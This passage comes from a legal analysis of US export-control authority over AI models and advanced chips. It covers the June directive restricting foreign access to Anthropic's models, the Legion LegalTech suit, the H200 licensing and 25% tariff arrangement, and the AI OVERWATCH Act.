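The government has a weaker case for controlling access by an employee who only uses the finished model. The Harvard Law Review essay recounts a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that "potential access" to technology is not a release either, because neither reveals the technology. An employee who types questions into Fable learns no more about its weights than a customer does. The June letter covered both kinds of employee, and Rozenshtein warned that such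 a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

### A user abroad who sends a prompt

When someone abroad uses a model hosted on an American server, the prompt enters the United States and the answer leaves it, but the weights stay on the server. BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. It also said in several opinions that a company does not export software by hosting it on an American server for foreign users, as long as they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. The law firm Wiley summarizes these opinions in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The AI Diffusion Rule was consistent with them, since BIS wrote that the rule imposed "no new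 restrictions" on access through apps and programming interfaces.

The government has two arguments that the Toronto lawyer nevertheless receives something controlled. The first relies on distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this, and a rival that distils a model gets part of what it would get by stealing the weights. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing distillation to reconstructing source code from object code. Engineers can sometimes do this with much labour, yet BIS does not treat giving object code to a foreign person in the United States as a deemed export. It would be odd to treat the possibility of distillation more strictly, especially when most users ask only a few questions a day. Distillation also produces a second model with different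 weights, so even successful distillation does not transfer the original file.

The other argument is that a model's answer may itself be technology if it contains information that someone needs to develop a controlled item, such as certain equipment or software for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein considers this arguable, and it is persuasive when applied to a single answer. An American engineer who emailed the same information to a foreign client would need a licence, and it should make no difference that a model wrote the message.

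But the theory covers only the dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not keep such answers from foreign users, a factual point the two sides disputed. Commerce also did not make this argument in the letter. It named the two models rather than any class of answers, and according to Mayer Brown, it did not identify the items that the models would help someone develop or use. ECRA's final clause, which allows other action necessary to carry out the act, might support a temporary shutdown while a company repairs a proven leak of controlled information, but it is a weak basis for requiring a license for every answer, including routine ones such as contract summaries.

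ECRA also lets BIS regulate what US persons do for foreign military, security or intelligence services, even if nothing is exported. If Anthropic knowingly ran a model for a Chinese intelligence agency, BIS could regulate that service as an activity, wherever the weights were. This narrower power would not affect the Toronto lawyer. Congress thus gave the executive a way to regulate the users section 744.22 covers, but Commerce chose a much broader one.

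### What the bills in Congress imply

On January 12, 2026, five months before the letter, the U.S. House of Representatives passed the *Remote Access Security Act* by 369 votes to 22. The bill would add a definition of "remote access" to ECRA. BIS could then regulate remote access alongside exports, reexports and transfers, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It could do so only if the government determined that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to the language quoted in Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. On June 25, while the Anthropic directive was in force, FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) was still urging Congress to close what the advocacy group called a loophole.

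Mayer Brown infers from the vote that the House believed BIS lacked this power. The inference is fair, but it does not settle whether BIS has the power. Legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power the executive may already have, and one chamber's opinion in 2026 is poor evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. The bill's supporters were thinking mainly of Chinese companies that rent American chips through the cloud. The vote is also much weaker evidence than Congress's refusal to grant seizure power in 1947, because the Senate has not rejected anything.

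The ENFORCE Act of 2024, which would have amended ECRA to give the executive express power over exports of AI systems, raises a similar question about models themselves. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it, but it never became law. Its failure is weak evidence of whether ECRA reaches weights, because ECRA already covers software and technology, and a sponsor may want explicit language for a new product even where general language would be enough.

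ECRA's own history is more damaging to the government's case. Congress based the 2018 act on the familiar terms "export", "reexport" and "in-country transfer". By then, BIS had been advising companies for nine years that remote use of hosted software was none of these. That advice makes it hard to claim that Congress silently included remote use in 2018, although it does not bind BIS forever and concerned ordinary software and computing, which can do far less than Fable.

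The control on foreign users' prompts therefore probably falls outside zone one. If Congress has left the subject open, the control belongs in zone two, where the government would need some independent presidential power or a long practice that Congress had accepted. The executive could show such a practice in *Dames & Moore*, but here the settled practice was to leave remote use unregulated. A court that gave great weight to the 2018 history might even place the control in zone three, though it would have to infer a prohibition that Congress never wrote.

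### IEEPA as a substitute

IEEPA initially looks more promising because its power over property with a foreign interest does not depend on an export. A foreign customer's paid subscription might count as such property, and the Treasury Department's sanctions office already uses IEEPA to restrict certain cloud services to Russia. But the President would still need a declared emergency that fits. The Harvard Law Review essay considers a 2019 order on threats to American communications technology and finds it a poor match, because the order dealt with technology entering the country and with foreign adversaries, a category that would hardly include a Canadian software developer.

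IEEPA also has an exemption, often called the Berman Amendment, that bars the President from using the act to regulate the export of information or informational materials, whatever their format. Congress had publications, films and recordings in mind, but a contract summary or translated article from a model looks much like the text the exemption protects. The government could reply that the sanctions rules protect only materials that already exist, whereas a model generates its answer on request. That argument is weaker for weights, which exist in full before anyone sends them, though calling billions of numbers "informational material" stretches the term.

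Section 4813(b) applies the exemption to ECRA as well as IEEPA, although the Harvard Law Review essay treats it as a limit on IEEPA that the export regulations lack. The exemption does not cover exports controlled on national security grounds under ECRA's predecessor, but most of that act has been repealed, so it is open to argument how much this exclusion helps the government with a new technology. IEEPA is at best a doubtful replacement for ECRA here.

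### The Legion suit and the rule of November 2026

The only known challenge came from Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. It had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. On June 23 it sued the government in the federal district court in Washington. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company asked the court to set the directive aside and planned to seek a preliminary injunction. Legion claimed that the directive exceeded ECRA, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), and it also raised the argument about informational materials. ECRA's exemption from most of the Administrative Procedure Act would have been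 an obstacle to the claim under that act. The claim that Commerce had exceeded ECRA was more promising.

Anthropic did not join the suit. Legion may have gone to court first because a customer has less to fear from BIS than a company that needs its licences. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, reports that Legion dropped the case after the government restored access. The court never decided whether a prompt from Canada involves an export.

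The Bureau of Industry and Security addressed remote access again in November 2026, but it did so by regulating chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to get a licence to export advanced chips anywhere if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold for significant computing power is 12 million points, or about 2,400 A100s. The requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after receiving the chips.

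This rule has a firmer basis in ECRA than the June letter because BIS attached the restriction to an item that does cross a border, and a later change of use abroad can itself be an in-country transfer. An operator in Norway that begins renting its chips to a Chinese laboratory may therefore make a transfer without moving any machines. The law firm Morrison Foerster nevertheless argues in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements are contestable, since companies had relied on the cloud opinions. The rule also weakens the inference from the Remote Access Security Act, because BIS did part of what the bill would authorize without waiting for the Senate.

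In the November rule, BIS formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule and deleted entry 4E091, the only entry on the control list written for model weights. The rule placed no control on models.

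## Withdrawn rules, paid export permission and the limits Congress sets

A power to impose export controls generally includes a power to remove them. ECRA lets the Secretary of Commerce create exceptions and tells the government to restrict exports only as far as necessary. It also says the President "shall control" exports, so an order ending every control on China would be hard to defend. But Congress left the executive to decide which chips need a licence and how readily to grant one. Charging for a licence is harder to justify, because ECRA forbids certain fees and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

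### The AI Diffusion Rule after May 13, 2025

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide limits on chips and model weights, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The announcement did not amend the Code of Federal Regulations, and BIS repealed most of the rule only in November 2026, as part of its rule on remote access to chips. The Diffusion Rule therefore remained law for about eighteen months after the announcement, and a company that shipped chips without a licence the rule required was violating it.

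The repeal rests on the same section of ECRA as the original rule, so it belongs in zone one. Non-enforcement rests on the executive's general discretion over which violations to pursue. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review such choices, but it left open whether they could do so when an agency abandons its statutory duties. BIS does not appear to have abandoned its duties, since it kept enforcing the older chip controls.

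Non-enforcement protected companies less than a repeal would have, because it could end without warning. The government generally has five years to seek civil penalties, so a later administration could have pursued shipments made during this period. The companies would have had a good defence, since BIS had publicly told them that it would not apply the rule. BIS gained little by delaying a repeal, because ECRA exempted it from ordinary rulemaking procedure and it could have repealed the rule without inviting comments.

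### From the H20 ban to the H200 rule

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with a processing score below the 2023 thresholds. In April 2025 BIS told the company by letter that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, and the administration announced a ban on sales. In July the administration allowed them. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the far more powerful H200 there, for a 25% share. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) describes these reversals as a break with the long-standing American position that security controls are not negotiable.

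BIS carried out the December decision with a January 2026 rule. It had previously presumed that it would deny licences to send H200s to China, but it now considers applications case by case for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. An independent laboratory in the United States must first test the chips to confirm that they meet the rule's technical limits. Exporters must certify, among other things, that their Chinese customers screen their own users to keep the chips from the Chinese military. Shipments of each chip may not exceed half of its American sales, a ceiling that Khawam says would still let China buy the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s.

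ECRA plausibly authorizes all of this. An exporter still needs a licence, and the act lets the Secretary attach conditions to it. The administration's reason also fits ECRA's purposes, which include American leadership in technology. David Sacks argued for the White House that Chinese AI systems should run on American chips, because a ban would give the market to Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations answered that no policy of selling these chips to China can be both enforceable and safe. He may be right, but ECRA leaves that judgment to the executive. The act requires BIS to deny a licence for an export that would significantly harm the American defence industrial base, and a challenger might argue that large sales to China would do so. A court would probably defer to BIS there too.

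### How the government collects the 25%

The January rule does not mention a payment. The day before BIS issued it, Trump signed Proclamation 11,002, which put a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips that includes the H200 and the MI325X. He cited as his authority Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, a statute on imports. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains how the two measures work together. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they enter the United States for the laboratory test, so the government can collect a tariff before they leave for China.

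Suppose customs officials value an H200 from Taiwan at $30,000. If the buyer is in Shanghai, the chip has to pass through an American laboratory, and the importer owes a $7,500 tariff. If the buyer runs a data centre in Ohio, the importer owes nothing, because the proclamation exempts chips for American data centres. It also exempts chips for research, startups, repairs, the public sector, and most consumer and industrial uses, and lets the Commerce Secretary add further exemptions. If a factory in Arizona made the same chip for the buyer in Shanghai, nobody would owe the tariff, because the chip would not have been imported.

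### ECRA's ban on licence fees

ECRA forbids any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of an application for an export licence. No court appears to have interpreted this provision.

Opponents of the charge point out that the President and BIS acted within a day of each other, and that the tariff falls on the chips that BIS had just made easier to export. They read "in connection with" to cover a payment that the government collects under another statute, if the payment is tied to the licence. Supporters reply that the tariff is legally separate because it might apply to some chips that stay in the United States and would not apply to American-made chips that go to China.

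The government could also argue that the words "submission, processing, or consideration" suggest Congress meant administrative fees, such as a few hundred dollars for reading an application, while a quarter of a chip's value is the price of the permission itself. This is a fair reading of the text, but it would oddly mean that Congress banned small fees for handling an application and allowed enormous ones for granting it.

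If ECRA's ban on fees covers the 25% charge, the charge falls in zone three unless Section 232 authorizes it. A court would then have to reconcile the two statutes, and could do so by holding that the President's power over imports does not extend to selling export licences. The 15% arrangement of August 2025 is harder to defend. The companies were to pay a share of their revenue from licensed exports, so the government could not describe the payment as an import tariff. The companies' consent does little to help the government's case, because ECRA forbids it to charge the fee and makes no exception for companies that agree to pay.

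### Whether the tariff adjusts imports

Section 232 lets the President "adjust the imports" of an article if the Commerce Secretary has investigated and found that the imports threaten national security. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that this power includes charging import fees. *Learning Resources*, which held that IEEPA does not authorize the President to impose tariffs, contrasted IEEPA with Section 232. The President can therefore put tariffs on chips under Section 232, as long as they serve to adjust imports.

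According to the proclamation, the Secretary found that the United States makes too few chips and depends on foreign suppliers. A tariff on Taiwanese chips that stop at an American laboratory on their way to China does little to reduce that dependence. Most of these chips would not have entered the country if BIS had not required testing there. The government had already announced a first version of the arrangement four months before the Secretary reported. The Congressional Research Service notes that critics could accuse the administration of "adjusting imports to impose tariffs", which reverses the order in the statute.

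The government can answer that a chipmaker could avoid the tariff by moving production to the United States, as the Secretary's findings call for. Courts have also traditionally given Presidents some deference under Section 232, although *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, may have weakened that practice. The tariff does create an incentive to move production, but it applies to chips for China, which BIS caps at half of American sales, while the exemptions remove it for most or all of the larger home market. The exemptions therefore make the tariff look more like a charge for exporting than a measure against imports.

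### The constitutional ban on export taxes

The Constitution's Export Clause states that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." It binds Congress as well as the President. If it applies to the 25% charge, no statute can authorize the charge, including an amended ECRA or Section 232, so the charge would fail even in zone one.

The Supreme Court has read the Export Clause broadly. It has struck down taxes on the shipping documents for exports and on the insurance of export cargoes, because such taxes burden exporting almost as directly as a tax on the goods. It has allowed general taxes that also reach exporters, such as a tax on a company's whole net income. A tax is invalid if it falls on goods while they are being exported, or applies to goods because they are intended for export.

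If the exemptions cover every domestic use, the 25% tariff applies only to chips headed abroad, and it applies because of their destination. A court that looked at how the tariff operates could well find it unconstitutional, even though it is formally a tax on imports and may not match the exported chips exactly.

The laboratory test may have made this problem worse. An H20 that travelled directly from Taiwan to China under the August 2025 arrangement was arguably not "exported from any State". An H200 that enters the United States for testing and then leaves for China fits those words much better.

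The government may charge exporters a user fee for a service it provides, but the fee has to correspond to the exporter's use of that service. A tariff of 25% of a chip's value does not meet this requirement, since testing a chip costs no more when its price doubles. The administration does not appear to have defended the charge as a user fee.

### Who could sue over the charge

A federal court will hear a challenge only from someone whom the charge has injured and whom a ruling could help. Nvidia would qualify if it paid the tariff, but it has little reason to sue, because if it won, the government could refuse the licences and Nvidia would lose the sales. An American AI company that competes with Nvidia's Chinese customers would have a reason to sue if the sales hurt it, but it would not qualify, because removing the charge would only make the chips cheaper for its rivals.

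In January 2026 two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware, arguing that ECRA forbids the government to require the payments. They asked only for access to company records, so winning would not have ended the arrangement. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China, so the dispute may also matter less in practice. The Congressional Research Service concludes that if nobody with standing sues, Congress's response may determine in practice whether the executive can make such arrangements.

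### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Congress first considered a response in 2025, when Senator Jim Banks sponsored the GAIN AI Act. The Act would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before exporting to China and other countries of concern. The Senate passed it, but Congress left it out of the final defence bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it. Its failure is weak evidence that Congress approved of the sales, since one chamber had voted to restrict them.

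The AI OVERWATCH Act would go further and write limits on licensing into ECRA itself. The original House bill, from December 2025, would have barred certain licences unless Congress approved them by law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a softer version in January 2026 by 42 votes to 2. In June its chairman, Brian Mast, offered similar text for the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which contains that text, divides data-centre chips into two classes using the same processing score as the existing controls.

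| Chip | Class in the June text | What BIS must do with an application for China |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20, score 2,368 | Covered, because of its fast memory | Notify Congress and wait 30 days |
| Nvidia H200, score about 15,800 | Covered | Notify Congress and wait 30 days |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation), score about 36,000 | Restricted, because its score is above 21,000 | Deny it |
| A new chip first sold in 2027, score 5,000 | Restricted, because it is new and scores at least 4,800 | Deny it |

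The rule for new chips would stop Nvidia from repeating what it did with the A800 and the H20.

For a covered chip, BIS would have to send two congressional committees the application and the proposed licence, including the quantity and the end user. It would also have to certify that the customer does not and will not support China's military, intelligence or surveillance capabilities, and that the sale will not reduce the supply of chips to American buyers. BIS could then issue the licence after 30 days (60 in summer) unless Congress had enacted a joint resolution against it. Such a resolution needs the President's signature or, if vetoed, a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

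Under this procedure, the zone would depend on timing. If BIS approved an H200 sale without notifying Congress, before the 30 days passed, or after Congress enacted a resolution, it would be acting in zone three. If the period passed without a resolution, the approval would stay in zone one. Any approval of a B200 sale would fall in zone three. The text would also cancel existing licences for covered chips and freeze new ones until 14 days after the administration sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race with China.

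The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Banks introduced in April with Elizabeth Warren and four other senators, has the same two classes and the same waiting period but no clause on a joint resolution. Even without one, Congress can pass a law against a particular export at any time, and the waiting period gives it notice and a chance to act before the chips leave.

In July Banks put a revised version of the AI OVERWATCH Act into a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) describes the revised act as affirming President Trump's existing ban on exporting the most advanced chips and extending it for 18 months. If so, it would have little immediate effect on Blackwell chips, but the President could no longer lift the ban on his own, the way he did for the H20.

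### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The House passed its defence bill 216 to 212 on July 22, eight days after a vote to begin debate on the Senate's bill failed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Support for chip limits grew in November, after reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with a businesswoman whom American authorities suspected of spying for China. Beijing denied that she was a spy. House Speaker Mike Johnson then spoke of a "developing consensus" on limiting China's access to the chips, The Korea Times reported in *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

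On December 3 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the AI OVERWATCH Act and two other chip bills to the defence bill. Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. The agreed version, according to Faisal, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Congress had not yet passed the combined bill. In Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thought Trump would have to sign it because he wants the military spending. Until the bill becomes law, it does not change which Youngstown zone a licence falls in.

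### The objection from the President's foreign affairs power

Some opponents argue that the AI OVERWATCH Act would infringe on the President's power over foreign affairs. Sacks wrote "Correct" when he reposted a social media post that called the bill an assault on presidential authority.

Khawam replies that the Constitution gives the power over foreign commerce to Congress, which has passed four comprehensive statutes on dual-use exports since 1949. The procedure for covered chips also closely resembles one in the Arms Export Control Act, which since the 1970s has required the President to notify Congress before major arms sales, usually 30 days ahead, and has let Congress block them by joint resolution. No court has struck down the arms sales procedure, but this is limited evidence that it is constitutional, because members of Congress have introduced about 300 such resolutions and none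 has stopped a sale, so no President has needed to defy one.

Khawam's examples of outright restrictions better support the ban on restricted chips. Congress has prohibited arms exports to state sponsors of terrorism, subject to a presidential waiver. In its fiscal 1999 defence bill, it responded to technology transfers to China by moving commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's controls to the State Department's stricter ones. This overrode an executive decision to relax controls on a civilian technology, which is close to what the AI OVERWATCH Act would do.

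A President who approved a prohibited sale would have to rely on *Zivotofsky*, the Jerusalem birthplace case, which was a rare presidential win in zone three. The majority held that the President alone has the power to recognize foreign governments, partly because the Constitution gives the President the duty to receive ambassadors, and partly because the country needs a single position on which governments are legitimate. It struck down the birthplace statute for forcing the President to contradict his own position in an official document. Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting, objected that the Court had never before accepted a President's direct defiance of a statute in foreign affairs.

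Licensing the export of a B200 does not involve recognizing a foreign government, and the *Zivotofsky* majority gave an embargo as an example of what Congress may enact when it disagrees with a President's decision on recognition. A President could argue more plausibly that chip sales are a bargaining tool in talks with Beijing, and that a fixed ban interferes with diplomacy, which the Constitution largely leaves to him. The ban would limit what he can offer, as tariff laws and arms embargoes do, but he could still negotiate, decide what to say, and ask Congress to change the law.
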